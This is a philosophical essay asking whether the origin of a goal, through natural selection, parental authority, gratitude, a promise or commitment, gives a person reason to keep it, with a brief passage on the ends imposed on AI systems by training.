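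An account on which a thing's function is whatever effect explains why it is there counts too many effects as functions. Christopher Boorse objected that a man may be too obese to exercise and stay obese because he doesn't exercise. His obesity is there because it prevents exercise, but preventing exercise is not its function. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) avoids the problem by defining functions in terms of copying. Roughly, a thing has the "proper function" of doing F if it is a copy of earlier things and exists partly because those earlier things did F. The man's obesity doesn't meet this condition, because it isn't a copy of anything that spread by keeping people from exercising.

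On Millikan's account, a heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping because its ancestors pumped, and it is defective because it can't perform that function. Things can have a function even if they rarely perform it. For example, the function of sperm is to reach an egg, though hardly any do.

Functions of this kind depend on origin. If lightning struck a swamp and happened to assemble an exact duplicate of a healthy heart, the duplicate would pump just as well, but it would have no proper function, and if it stopped it would not be malfunctioning. When we apply the variation test to the two hearts, changing only the history does make a difference. But it is a difference in the standard we can judge them by. To get from there to Ines's reasons, someone would have to argue as follows:

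1. Natural selection preserved an attachment to land in Ines's ancestors because it kept them where they could feed their children.
2. So the function of her attachment is to keep her on such land.
3. So if her attachment fails to keep her there, it is defective.
4. So Ines has a reason to keep her attachment.

Lines 2 and 3 follow from line 1 if we define functions historically. They are still descriptive, since "defective" here means only that something fails to do what explains its existence. This is why historical functions are no exception to Hume's law. Line 4 doesn't follow, and it is about Ines, whereas line 3 is about her attachment.

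A vasectomy cuts ducts that exist because such ducts carried sperm, and afterwards they no longer carry it. Whether a man has reason to have the operation depends on things like his health and whether he and his wife want more children. Some moralists in the natural-law tradition would object to it, but their objection relies on further premises about human nature or God's purposes. A woman with a failing heart has an excellent reason to see a doctor, but only because she wants to live or because her life is worth saving. She would have the same reason if her heart were the duplicate from the swamp.

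A goal may also have different functions under different accounts of function. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists accounts that tie an artefact's function to its designers' intentions, its users' practices and goals, its causal role in a larger system, or its history. Even one kind of tool can have several purposes. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright observed in his Gifford Lectures that a knife that carves meat well may be poor at cutting the pages of a book. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) uses a distinction between a thing's function by design and its function in use, and argues that its use can eventually become its purpose.

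Ines's parents gave her the goal so that she would support them in old age, she has used it for twenty years to give her days structure, and her devotion to it now keeps half a dozen people employed. Only the first of these functions belongs to the goal's origin. Nobody thinks a bayonet that has been used as a poker for a century is failing at its real job, so a defender of the principle would have to explain why a goal's original function should outrank its later ones.

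### A good instrument of torture

A thumbscrew is well made if it turns smoothly, holds its position and causes great pain without killing. The better it meets this standard, the more reason we have to destroy it. Similarly, we can imagine a tyrant who raises two brothers to be torturers because he needs confessions. The first brother never flinches. The second does the work but begins to feel sick at it, and he can tell that he is losing the goal. By the standard that the tyrant's purpose sets, the first brother is a success and the second is turning out badly. It would be strange to conclude that the second brother therefore has a reason to hold on to his cruelty.

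Someone could insist, as Schroeder does for wicked ends generally, that he has a very weak reason. The variation test makes this hard to accept. Compare him with a man who became equally cruel through a blow to the head and is now recovering. According to the principle, the brother has something to be said for staying cruel that the injured man lacks, namely that a tyrant planned it. (If the tyrant had a right to the brothers' obedience, that might be a reason, but it would come from his authority and not from his purpose.)

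Even when a goal has a good purpose, learning that purpose may only draw the holder's attention to a reason they already had. Suppose Ines's grandfather taught his family to love the vineyard because its terraces hold up the hillside above the village school. When Ines learns this, she discovers a strong reason to look after the terraces, and perhaps to stay devoted to the vineyard if nobody else would look after them. Her reason is that the hillside might fall on the school, and she would have the same reason if her grandfather had never thought about landslides and her love of the vineyard came from a blow to the head.

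The same distinction applies to artificial intelligence. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, compares the ends of advanced AI systems to the function of a bed. Nothing in wood tends towards sleep, but once a carpenter sets out to make a bed, it has to be stable and roughly level. Fourie thinks that people also impose ends on AI systems from outside, by designing, training and deploying them. If he is right, those ends could give us a standard for calling a system good or bad, though the standard may be unclear, because he allows that training, deployment and the surrounding institutions can impose different ends on one system. But the comparison doesn't show that a system has a reason to keep its ends. The necessity Fourie describes is relative to an end someone has already fixed, and a bed that wobbles fails to meet a standard without ignoring a reason. *Agency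 and Architectural Limits* (2026) distinguishes systems that norms govern from those that people merely evaluate against norms, and argues that norms do not govern current AI systems based on optimisation. Even if a system could respond to reasons, it would be in the position of the two brothers, and having been trained for a purpose would not be enough to give it a reason to keep that purpose.

### Natural goodness

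Fourie contrasts the bed with an oak, which grows and reproduces by its own nature and not because a maker gave it a purpose. Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) is the strongest attempt to show that, for human beings, the standard and the reason are not separate.

Foot starts with plants and animals. An oak with shallow roots is defective because oaks need deep roots to stay upright, and an owl that can't see in the dark is defective because owls hunt at night. These judgements rest on general statements about how a species lives, which Michael Thompson calls Aristotelian categoricals. Not all such statements set a standard. Blue tits have a blue patch on the head, but if the patch plays no part in their lives, a bird without one has no defect.

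None of this depends on anybody's purposes for the oak or the owl. R. M. Hare denied that "horse" is a functional word like "screwdriver". *John Hare's God's Command* (Moral Apologetics) reports John Hare's answer that the usefulness of horses to riders is only a secondary kind of goodness, which leaves room for a goodness of the horse's own. John Hare also notes that R. M. Hare took his examples from domesticated animals, which people have bred for their own uses, while Foot took hers from wild animals such as wolves.

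A natural defect need not harm the creature that has it. *Philippa Foot's Theory of Natural Goodness* (Levy, 2009) gives Foot's examples of a honeybee that doesn't dance to guide other bees to nectar and a wolf that eats with the pack without helping it hunt. Foot then turns to human beings, whose good is more than staying alive and having children. Levy thinks we can still describe human life well enough to say that someone who lacks the mental capacity to learn a language or to work with others has a defect.

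Foot's step from capacities like these to the will is controversial. Human beings depend on each other's help and honesty as wolves depend on the pack, so she holds that a person who cares nothing for other people's needs has a defective will, in the same sense that an oak can have defective roots. She had opposed a sharp division between describing and evaluating since her first articles. Voorhoeve (2009), in *Conversations on Ethics*, mentions her treatment of courage and temperance, concepts she thought both describe and evaluate a person.

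One objection is that meeting the standard of one's kind is not always good. *An Ebola-like microbe and the limits of kind-based goodness* imagines a living counterpart of the thumbscrew, a form of life whose members meet their standard by causing destruction for its own sake. Foot could reply that such a microbe is good only as a microbe of that kind and that we have every reason to wipe it out. But then being good of one's kind doesn't in general determine what anyone has reason to want, so she has to explain what is special about human beings.

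### The wolf that asks why

In *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995), John McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason. It can now consider lying low during the hunt and still taking its share of the meat, and it asks why it should hunt with the others. The reply that wolves need to hunt together is about wolves in general and may not hold for this wolf, just as "Human beings have thirty-two teeth" doesn't settle how many teeth a particular person has.

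Even if this wolf does need the pack, it can still ask how much that should matter to it. For McDowell, reason lets a creature discover its nature and also step back from it and ask what bearing it has on what to do. The wolf could admit that it is a bad wolf and see that as no reason to change. If a relative told Ines that people need roots, she could answer in the same two ways. She may be one of those who would thrive at sea, and if she isn't, she can still ask how much her need for roots should count against the neighbour's offer.

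Foot's best reply is that if only the prospect of more meat would satisfy the wolf, it is already assuming that reasons come from appetite or self-interest. Many philosophers have first settled what is rational and then asked whether morality meets that standard. According to *Foot's Natural Goodness and the Good of Nature* (2002), Foot reverses this order and treats goodness "as setting a necessary condition of practical rationality". She took the idea from Warren Quinn, who asked why practical rationality would matter so much if it meant only serving our desires, however shameful.

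On this view, practical reason is a human power that, like eyesight, can be good or defective. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Philippa Foot* gives the example of someone whose commitment to fashion overrides his concern for more basic needs. Foot would say that he is not practically rational, since a rational person recognises that whatever sustains human life matters more than what is merely pleasant. If he then asks why he should be rational, he is asking for a reason where no further reason can be given.

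On this view, a wolf with reason, like the one McDowell imagines, would no longer be quite like other wolves. It would live by reasoning, and how such creatures live would determine what counts as reasoning well. If they still lived by hunting together, "the pack needs you" could be a complete answer to a wolf that asked why it should join the hunt, and a wolf that didn't see that as a reason would be reasoning badly.

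This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that self-interest needs no defence but concern for others does. Every theory of practical reason has to take something as given, and a desire-based theory also has to explain why desires matter. But the reply doesn't establish that facts about how a species lives determine what good reasoning is. A Kantian could agree that practical reason can be good or defective but hold that the standards are the same for all rational beings, whatever their species needs. The wolf could also grant that wolves like it generally reason in a certain way and ask whether they are right to.

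In *Foot without Achilles' Heel*, Hlobil and Nieswandt take up a version of this worry, that merely natural facts cannot be rationally normative. They also argue that a common criticism misinterprets Foot. Critics take her to derive our other obligations from an obligation to be a good human being, and then ask where that obligation comes from. On Hlobil and Nieswandt's reading, she doesn't start from such an obligation. If Ines's neighbour is hungry, his hunger is her reason to feed him, and she doesn't also need to think that good human beings feed people. This reading makes Foot's view more plausible. It also means that human nature explains why someone who responds to hunger is reasoning well, while the hunger itself favours the act.

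### Whether Foot's reply depends on origin

If Foot is right, Ines has some reasons because of the kind of creature she is, but it doesn't follow that she has them because of how her goals arose. In *Natural Goodness*, Foot distinguishes a function from an adaptation. Calling a feature an adaptation makes a claim about the history of a species, whereas a feature's function, in her sense, is the part it plays in the lives of the species' members at a certain time. In *Philippa Foot on Goodness and Virtue*, Settegast attributes much of the book's cool early reception to critics who read Foot's talk of species and life-forms as scientific biology.

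We can apply the variation test to a whole species. If wolves had come into existence by accident last week and lived exactly as they do now, Millikan would have to deny that their hearts or habits had any proper function yet. Foot could still say that a wolf that shirks the hunt is defective, because wolves live by hunting in packs.

Origin may still matter in one way, because a creature probably belongs to its species partly by descent. Ines's ancestry may therefore help to make her human, and so subject to human standards. But she is human in every version of her story. Whether her parents taught her devotion to a place or a hypnotist implanted it, it is part of a good life for her only if it is part of a good human life.

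A goal can meet the historical standard and fail Foot's. Suppose the boy whose parents taught him to hate the neighbours learned quickly because natural selection had favoured hostility to rival families. His hostility would then serve its function, in Millikan's sense, when it drove the neighbours out of the village, even though his will would be defective on Foot's account.

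## Whether a creator's authority or a past promise gives a reason

The tyrant's plans gave the two brothers no reason to stay cruel, but a right to their obedience might have done. Ines could claim such a right for her parents. They told her to keep the vineyard going, she might say, and they were entitled to tell her. The principle would then be:

*If someone with authority over an agent commanded her to take up a goal, she has a reason to keep it.*

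If a passing cyclist ordered Ines to devote her life to vines, she would have no reason to obey. Anyone who relies on this principle therefore has to explain what parents have that the cyclist lacks.

### Cudworth's argument about commands

Ralph Cudworth, a seventeenth-century Cambridge philosopher, argued that a command can't create the authority behind it. His target was voluntarism, the view that all obligations come from someone's commands or decisions. Schroeder (2005), in *Cudworth and Normative Explanations*, sets out the argument against the version on which they all come from God's commands:

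1. If a stranger commands someone to fetch his slippers, she has no obligation to fetch them. If God commands her to love her neighbour, she ought to do it.
2. So God's commands have an authority that the stranger's commands lack.
3. This authority consists in the fact that people ought to do what God commands.
4. According to voluntarism, people ought to do something only because God has commanded it. So they ought to obey God only because he has commanded them to obey him.
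5. But that command could not create the obligation. If people had no obligation to obey beforehand, the command would make no difference, and if they already had one, it would add nothing.

Cudworth also imagined a ruler who made a law requiring people to obey him. He wrote that everyone would think such a law "ridiculous and absurd".

Ines's principle is more modest than voluntarism, because she can accept that many of her reasons have nothing to do with commands. But Cudworth's argument still limits how she can defend it. If her brother doubts that their father had any authority over his grown children, she can't answer that their father often told them to obey him, because she needs a reason to obey that his orders did not create.

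### Schroeder's diagnosis

Schroeder thinks that the argument, as it stands, trades on an ambiguity. "People ought to do what God commands" has two readings:

- Conditional: if God commands someone to do a thing, she ought to do it.
- Categorical: there is something everyone already ought to do, namely obey God.

The conditional could be true even if God had never commanded anything and nobody had any obligations. It is enough to distinguish God from the stranger, and it doesn't state an obligation that the voluntarist has to explain. The categorical reading does state an obligation, which the voluntarist can't explain without circularity. So Cudworth needs to show that the conditional could be true only because of the categorical claim.

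Some conditionals do work like this. In Schroeder's example, a professor tells a poetry student to spend an hour every morning writing about whatever she is thinking about. On Monday she wakes up thinking about feather pillows, so she ought to write about them, and on Thursday she ought to write about a boy's smile because that is what she is thinking about. She has the same obligation every morning, and her thoughts determine what counts as meeting it. Schroeder calls this pattern the Standard Model. A fact explains why someone ought to do A by making A a way of doing B, which she ought to do anyway.

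If every explanation of an "ought" had to follow the Standard Model, Cudworth would be right. But the same reasoning would refute any theory that explained all our obligations in one way, whether by self-interest, a hypothetical contract or the production of the most good. It would also mean that if one man ought to ski because he likes skiing, and another ought to help his sister study because she is his sister, the difference must be explained by something that everyone ought to do. There may be such a thing, but it would be surprising if an argument about commands could prove it.

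Most explanations outside ethics don't follow this pattern. Schroeder's example is Marcus, who is north of Chicago because he is in Milwaukee. This explanation doesn't require another place that he was already north of. Even if he were at the South Pole, and so north of nowhere, going to Milwaukee would put him north of Chicago, because Milwaukee is north of Chicago and being north of a city just is being somewhere north of it. Schroeder calls such explanations constitutive. A voluntarist could similarly say that for someone to have an obligation just is for her creator and saviour to have commanded something. This view may be false, but it doesn't require a prior obligation to obey.

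Cudworth and his eighteenth-century follower Richard Price had a separate argument against such definitions. They argued that "right" can't simply mean "commanded", because people can sensibly ask whether it is right to obey a command. But two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H2O" do. Schroeder concludes that Cudworth's argument refutes a constitutive view only if we already have another reason to think it is wrong. He also leaves open whether there are further kinds of normative explanation.

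His reply makes a divine command theory coherent, but it doesn't help Ines much with her parents. If having a reason to do something consisted in one's parents having commanded it, foundlings would have no reason to do anything. And if the boy's parents ordered him to drive out the neighbours, he would have a reason to do it simply because of what having a reason is. So parents' commands can be at most one source of reasons among others, and Ines still has to explain why they are a source at all.

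### Whether makers own what they make

Schroeder's voluntarist might say that we should obey God because he is all-loving, or because he is our creator. A being that loved us and knew everything would presumably command what was good for us, but a creator could be indifferent or malicious. If creation alone gives a right to command, something about making a person must confer that right.

John Locke thought that a creator's authority gives a reason in God's case. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), he wrote that human beings are God's workmanship and therefore God's property, so they may not destroy themselves or one another. By the same reasoning, parents would seem to own their children, and Locke's opponent Robert Filmer had derived the power of kings from the power of fathers. Locke answered that parents don't really make a child, because they don't know how to construct a living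 body and most fathers think only of their own pleasure when conceiving one.

This answer makes children's freedom depend on their parents' ignorance. A couple who understood embryology perfectly and chose all their daughter's genes would come much closer to being makers in Locke's sense, but few people would conclude that they owned her. The claim that makers own their products is attractive for pots and chairs because nobody can wrong a pot or a chair. Extending it to people requires an argument that making a person gives the same right, and citing pots and chairs would assume what is in dispute.

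Locke thought parents have a different kind of authority. They may give orders because they have a duty to look after children who can't yet reason for themselves. Their authority ends when the children grow up, although Locke thought the duty to honour one's parents lasts for life. On this view, Ines's father could tell her to help with the harvest when she was ten, but her mother can't order her to stay when she is forty.

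### Authority that serves its subjects

Joseph Raz argues, most fully in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), that one person normally has legitimate authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons she already has by following the first person's directives than by relying on her own judgement. This test doesn't depend on whether one person created the other.

Suppose a frost warden tells the valley's growers when to light their burners. He reads the night air better than Ines, one of the growers, and the burners work best if everyone lights them together. She already has a reason to save her buds, and she will save more of them by following him. Raz adds that a legitimate order replaces the reasons it rests on instead of being weighed alongside them. The warden has already taken the temperature into account, so if Ines added his order to her own reading of the thermometer,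 she would count the cold twice. He has no authority over whom she hires, and he would lose his authority over frost if he stopped checking the temperature at night.

Raz was writing about directives, but an installed goal can work like a standing directive. Suppose Ines's parents saw that their restless child would chase one scheme after another and regret them all, and that vineyard life would suit her. By teaching her to love it, they may have given her a goal that served her better than anything she would have chosen at eighteen. If so, she had good reason at that age to stick with it even when she couldn't see the point.

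That reason comes from the goal's fit with what was independently good for her. If her parents had misjudged her, the fact that they were her parents would not have given her that reason. If the hypnotist had known her just as well and implanted the goal on the same grounds, she would have had the same reason to keep it, even if she objected to his methods. By forty, she also has the accounts in front of her and long experience of what the work does to her, so she may now be the better judge.

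Raz later added that authority is legitimate only where getting a decision right matters more than making it oneself. Lighting the burners is such a decision, but choosing a husband is not, even if a matchmaker would choose better. Choosing what to devote one's life to seems more like choosing a husband than lighting the burners. Stephen Darwall makes the more basic objection that being good at telling people what they have reason to do doesn't give someone the standing to demand that they do it. If he is right, Ines's parents may have been excellent advisers without having authority over her. She could still have had reason to take their advice, but again because it was good advice.

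### Gratitude to the giver

Many people who reject the idea that their parents own them or know better still feel they owe their parents something. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens telling him he must obey them because they brought him into the world, raised him and educated him. Ines could argue in the same way that she must obey the people who actually raised her.

Gratitude is a response to a benefit given out of goodwill. It gives the recipient reasons to appreciate what the giver did, to help in return and to avoid hurting the giver needlessly, but not usually a reason to do whatever the giver would like. If a surgeon saves a man's life and hopes he will take up medicine, he owes her thanks, and perhaps a favour if she ever needs one, but he doesn't owe it to her to become a doctor. Similarly, Ines should make sure her mother is comfortable and tell her about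 the neighbour's offer before the village hears of it, but she could do both and still sell. Jane English goes further in "What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?" (1979), arguing that parents' sacrifices create no debt and that what grown children ought to do for their parents comes from the friendship between them.

Gratitude most strongly supports keeping the goal if the goal itself was a gift. Someone who throws away a jumper that her grandmother spent the winter knitting is ungrateful, even if her grandmother never finds out. Ines's parents spent far longer teaching her to love the vines, and dropping the goal casually might show contempt for what they did. But she has kept it for most of her life and is thinking hard about whether to give it up, so giving it up need not insult them, just as a person can outgrow a treasured jumper without insulting whoever made it. A gift also calls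 for gratitude only if it was a benefit, or at least if the giver meant it as one. If Ines began to suspect that her devotion had ruined her life, she could be grateful for her parents' good intentions, but these would hardly be a reason to keep the goal.

### From Jones's words to what he ought to do

Ines also promised her dying father that she would keep the vineyard going. Promises have long puzzled philosophers because people seem to create obligations just by speaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Hume's comparison of promising to transubstantiation, where a form of words and an intention supposedly change the nature of an object.

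Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, claimed that with promises we can get from facts to an "ought" without any moral premise. In outline, his derivation is as follows:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones promised to pay Smith.
3. So Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. So Jones ought to pay.

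To get from line 1 to line 2, Searle adds a claim about English, that anyone who says these words under certain conditions makes a promise, and a claim that those conditions hold. For example, Jones and Smith are conscious and speak English, and Jones means what he says and isn't acting, drugged or hypnotised. Searle treats all of these as empirical matters. Line 3 follows because promising is by definition placing oneself under an obligation. Lines 4 and 5 follow as long as other things are equal, which for Searle means only that nobody can in fact give a reason why Jones need not pay. If someone thinks this proviso contains a hidden value judgement, Searle is willing to move the proviso into the conclusion, because "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" still contains an "ought".

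The obvious objection is that the derivation relies on the principle that people ought to keep their promises. Searle agrees that the principle is true but thinks it is as empty as "Triangles have three sides", because if we recognise something as a promise, we have already granted that, other things being equal, the person ought to keep it. He thinks three mistakes make the principle look like a substantial moral claim. People confuse it with the question of whether we should have an institution of promising. They assume that if something else overrides a promise, there was never an obligation to keep it. And they treat "I hereby promise" as a description, perhaps of the speaker's state of mind, when saying it is the act of promising.

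### Hare's reply

R. M. Hare (1984) compares promising to baseball in *Gra w obiecywanie*, the Polish translation of his 1964 reply "The Promising Game". A player who meets certain conditions is out, and a player who is out must leave the field. "In baseball, a player who meets these conditions must leave the field" is true by definition, because baseball is the game with those rules. But the rule itself, which doesn't begin with "in baseball", is an instruction to players, and no definition of a word can make it true that a person must walk off a field.

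Hare thinks Searle makes a similar slip by relying on two meanings of "promise" at once. If promising just means saying certain words under certain conditions, line 2 follows from line 1, but it is a further claim that anyone who promises takes on an obligation. If promising means taking on an obligation by saying those words, line 3 follows from line 2, but it is a further claim that Jones's words had this effect.

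To show that the further claim is a moral one, Hare imagines a society whose members have obligations, such as feeding the children they decide to have, but no way of taking them on by speaking. Someone suggests that they start saying, "I hereby place myself under an obligation." The others don't see how saying this could oblige anyone to do anything. For the phrase to create an obligation, they would have to accept a new principle, that people ought to do what they say they are placing themselves under an obligation to do. Accepting it would require them to change how they act as well as how they talk.

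Once enough people accept the principle that promises ought to be kept, others can use the word "promise" without accepting it. Hare describes a Machiavellian politician who makes promises while believing that nobody has a duty to keep them. The politician depends on other people accepting the principle, but he doesn't contradict himself, any more than an opponent of fox-hunting who joins the hunt to help the fox escape. The premise that English speakers accept the rules of promising implies only that they think Jones ought to pay.

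Searle could insist that someone who denies that promises oblige hasn't understood the word, but Hare's politician understands it well enough to fool people with it. Hare also doubts the step from having once taken on an obligation to still being under it, one of two later steps that *How not to derive 'ought' from 'is'* singles out. The comparison with baseball can mislead too, because someone who dislikes baseball can stay at home, but Ines can't get out of her promise by disliking the custom of promising. Midgley says in *The Game Game* that philosophers often talk about games when they aren't sure why people have to obey certain rules, and that treating them as the rules of a game only postpones the question.

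### What Ines owes her father

Ines's words at the bedside meet Searle's conditions, so in the ordinary sense she made a promise. She would not have made one if the hypnotist had made her say those words. Her brother can admit that she promised and still ask whether the promise gives her a reason. She should answer with a moral principle and defend it.

Hare defends promise-keeping by asking whether he would want others to deceive him by breaking their promises. He wouldn't, so he can't accept a principle that allows people to break promises in general. But he can accept narrower exceptions if he would still accept them as the person who received the promise. Ines could imagine herself dying and asking her own daughter to carry on. She might well want her daughter to feel free to stop if the work was crippling her, but not just because someone offered a good price.

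According to Moral Apologetics, Foot's defence draws on Elizabeth Anscombe's point that people depend on promises to get each other to do things that human life requires. In *Natural Goodness*, Foot describes an explorer who had promised a servant never to photograph him. The servant was asleep and would never have known, but the explorer didn't take the picture, and Foot thinks he would have acted badly if he had. Ines's father will never find out what happens to the vineyard either, but if Foot is right, this doesn't release Ines from her promise.

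Ines's promise gives her a reason to make sure the vines are looked after, which may be less than she thinks. She could keep her word and still give up the goal, by hiring a manager or by selling to the neighbour on the condition that he looks after the vines. The promise supports keeping the goal only if she couldn't be relied on to do the work without caring about it, or if she promised to go on caring. People do promise to go on caring, as when they marry, but it is harder to see how anyone could keep such a promise by deciding to.

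### Committing oneself

Perhaps Ines has bound herself to the vineyard without promising anyone anything. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) argues that people can create reasons through what she calls internal commitments. Suppose Harry is fifty dollars short for a theatre ticket. A customer who knows him only as her barista probably has no reason to pay the difference, but a partner who is committed to him may have one, and may even have a reason to give him a kidney. A promise requires the other person to know about it, whereas a person can make an internal commitment alone. People can also commit themselves to projects, such as writing a book.

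According to Chang, a promise creates a reason by triggering a norm that already exists. Price similarly held that promising to do something doesn't change the nature of the act but makes it an instance of keeping a promise, which one ought to do anyway. This explanation fits the Standard Model. Chang thinks commitments work differently. In her example, committing oneself makes Harry's needs a reason without triggering a prior norm. She argues in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that norms, principles, interests and values can't adequately explain our capacity to create reasons by willing them.

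Chang accepts that merely intending to do something creates no reason to do it, although her view sounds like bootstrapping. Intending to cut off your thumb at noon, for example, gives you no reason to do so. She argues that a commitment is not an intention, a desire, or a belief that the person or project has special value. Someone from a long line of lawyers may drift into the law without ever being committed to it, and Ines may have drifted into the vineyard. If so, she lacks the kind of reason to keep the goal that Chang describes, however hard she has worked there.

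Chang calls her view hybrid voluntarism because it holds that some reasons come from the will and others exist whatever we decide. Elsewhere she confines the will's power to cases where these other reasons don't settle what to do. The would-be murderer can't give himself a reason to kill by committing himself to it, because he already has decisive reasons not to. If the case for keeping the vineyard and the case for selling it are both good and neither is better, Ines could give herself more reason to choose one by committing herself to it. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, Chang (2009) uses this idea to explain why one rational person may have most reason to work on Wall Street and another to teach.

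Even with these limits, the view gives Ines an uncertain reason to keep her goal. If she is free to commit herself, she is presumably free to withdraw the commitment, which she is now considering. A promise is different, since only the person who received it can release the person who made it. Chang could answer that a commitment binds in its own way. She mentions an unhappy wife who no longer wants to be with her husband but remains committed to him. But it is hard to tell how much of the wife's reason to stay comes from her commitment and how much from her vows, her husband's reliance on her and the years they have shared.

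### Changing only the history

Suppose a nurse who was at the bedside tells Ines that she never promised her father anything. Ines had a high fever that week and dreamed the conversation. Nothing about the vineyard or her feelings for it has changed, but she no longer has the promise as a reason, so the promise passes the variation test.

The other appeals to a giver are weaker. If Ines's father had no authority over her as an adult, it makes no difference whether he ordered her to stay or only hoped she would. Her parents' good judgement may give her a reason to trust the goal, but she would have the same reason if the goal came from an equally well-informed hypnotist. Gratitude does depend on history, since Ines would have nobody to thank for a devotion caused by a blow to the head, but it mainly affects how she should treat her parents. Commitments are harder to test because Chang counts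 a commitment as both an act and a lasting state. If the lasting state gives Ines a reason, it is part of her present situation, which the test holds fixed.

The nurse's story shows that Ines already accepts something like "If someone promised a dying person to do a thing, she has a reason to do it." Her brother may believe that obligations to a person end when that person dies, in which case the nurse's news would make no difference to him. He could also have more general doubts about promises. Murphy (2025), in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All the Rest*, argues that natural powers to create obligations, including the power to promise, do not exist.

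## Origins as evidence about whether a goal is worth keeping

A doctor's diploma is not a reason to swallow a pill, because the pill will work or fail whoever prescribed it. But the diploma is good evidence that the patient has a reason to swallow it. Ines could treat much of her history in this way. Her parents knew her, the land and the work, so the fact that they chose this goal for her may be a sign that it is a good one, even if they had no authority to choose it. The principle would be:

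*If a goal came from a process that tends to produce goals worth keeping, the agent has evidence that she has a reason to keep it.*

A goal's origin can also provide undermining evidence. If someone learns that her goal came from a process that had nothing to do with its worth, she loses some of her grounds for thinking she has a reason to keep it.

Both principles concern what Ines can justifiably believe, and neither implies that an origin creates or removes a reason. What someone can justifiably believe about their reasons can differ greatly from the reasons they have, as an example of Parfit's shows. If a dangerous treatment would save your life but you don't know that it would, taking it would be irrational, although it is what you have most reason to do. Similarly, the vineyard could still be worth keeping even if Ines lost all her grounds for thinking so.

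### The genetic fallacy

Many logic textbooks warn against the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by how it arose. A belief that the cat is on the mat may be true even if it came from a blow to the head, because its truth depends on where the cat is. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. Her position may still be right. If taking it had cost her campaign contributions instead, we might admire her courage, but she could still be wrong.

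Klement thinks the textbooks go too far, because some arguments from origins are good ones. For example:

1. Someone believes a claim.
2. Her belief came from a highly reliable process, one that produces true beliefs much more often than false ones.
3. So the claim is probably true.

If someone with good eyesight believes the cat is on the mat because she saw it there in daylight from a few feet away, the origin of her belief is strong evidence that it is true.

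It is harder to argue from a belief's origin that the belief is false. Most unreliable processes are haphazard, like asking a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and so is right half the time. Learning that a belief came from the toy may show that the believer has no justification, but it isn't evidence against the belief. An origin counts against a belief only if the process is what Klement calls anti-reliable, meaning that it produces mostly false beliefs. He suggests the example of teenagers who are determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe.

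A hypnotist who picked goals at random would therefore give Ines no evidence that the vineyard isn't worth keeping. She would have such evidence if a rival grower had paid him to implant goals that ruin people.

Origins also matter when someone has already relied on them. Klement's example is a man who is sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens but can't remember how he learned it. He knows that he doesn't form such beliefs at random, so he concludes that he probably read it somewhere reliable. Ines might similarly reason that, because she has felt sure of the vineyard's value for twenty years, she must have noticed something good about it. This argument fails if something else explains her certainty better, as the hypnotist's influence does. But it could fail even if the vineyard was as valuable as she thought.

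### The structure of a debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief loses its justification because of how it was caused. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the usual structure:

1. Causal premise: some process explains why a person believes a claim.
2. Epistemic premise: that process does not track the truth.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

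The second premise serves as a bridge principle. Literally, it only describes the process, but it supports the conclusion because we read it together with the general norm that nobody is justified in keeping a belief once she knows it came from a process unconnected with the truth. This norm is hard to deny, since someone who decided what to believe by flipping a coin could hardly go on believing it after remembering how she had decided.

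The causal premise requires more than showing that an off-track process contributed to a belief. The process has to explain the belief in a way that leaves no room for anything that does track the truth. Perhaps Einstein would never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that doesn't cast doubt on relativity. The process also has to explain why the belief persists. Ines may have first thought the vineyard worthwhile because her parents said so, but if tasting the wine and watching what the work does for the village now convince her, her parents' influence no longer debunks her belief. Her brother would have to show that her upbringing also distorts how she judges these things.

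According to Kahane, debunking matters most where people can appeal only to intuition. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save the five. Joshua Greene suggests that natural selection gave us a strong aversion to killing at close quarters, which people have done for a very long time, but not to killing by pulling levers. Peter Singer concludes that the intuition against pushing has no moral weight. If Greene's explanation is right and nothing else supports the intuition, we lose our justification for trusting it. But losing that justification doesn't prove that pushing someone is permissible, and debunking explanations may apply to both sides of a dispute.

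### What the argument presupposes, and how far it spreads

The epistemic premise assumes that there is an evaluative truth that the process could fail to track. Kahane points out that this commits debunkers to objectivism, the view that value doesn't depend on our attitudes. If the vineyard is valuable to Ines because she cares about it, it makes no sense to object that the hypnotist made her care without tracking its value. So whether the argument works against her depends partly on whether objectivism is true. Kahane notes the odd implication that someone could have to change her moral views simply because she became an objectivist.

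It is also hard to limit a debunking argument to its intended target. Greene asks whether we can comfortably ignore distant children in need when we do so only because our ancestors never dealt with distant people. But evolution also helps to explain why we think we should help anyone at all, so an egoist could use the same argument against helping children nearby. The argument applies to egoism too, since natural selection plainly favoured animals that looked after themselves.

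Sharon Street and Richard Joyce take the argument further. Darwin wrote that if we had evolved to live like hive-bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. If natural selection shaped our values this way and doesn't track an independent evaluative truth, objectivists seem to have no justification for their beliefs about value. Street concludes that we should reject objectivism. Joyce confines the argument to morality, accepts that our moral beliefs are unjustified, and suggests we might keep morality as a useful fiction.

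Kahane doubts that evolution explains every evaluative belief, since people in different cultures value such different things. If evolution explains some of these beliefs more than others, perhaps we should lower our confidence in each one in proportion. But he thinks even this would change our outlook far more than people who debunk one or two intuitions expect.

It is also unclear how anyone could know which processes track value. We can test a thermometer because we have other ways to find out how hot something is. But Ines can't call loving parents a reliable source of goals without already judging which goals are worth keeping. Someone who calls natural selection unreliable faces a similar problem. Natural selection made people care about their children, and most of us think children do matter. We would already need some view of what matters to call this concern mistaken, or correct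 only by luck.

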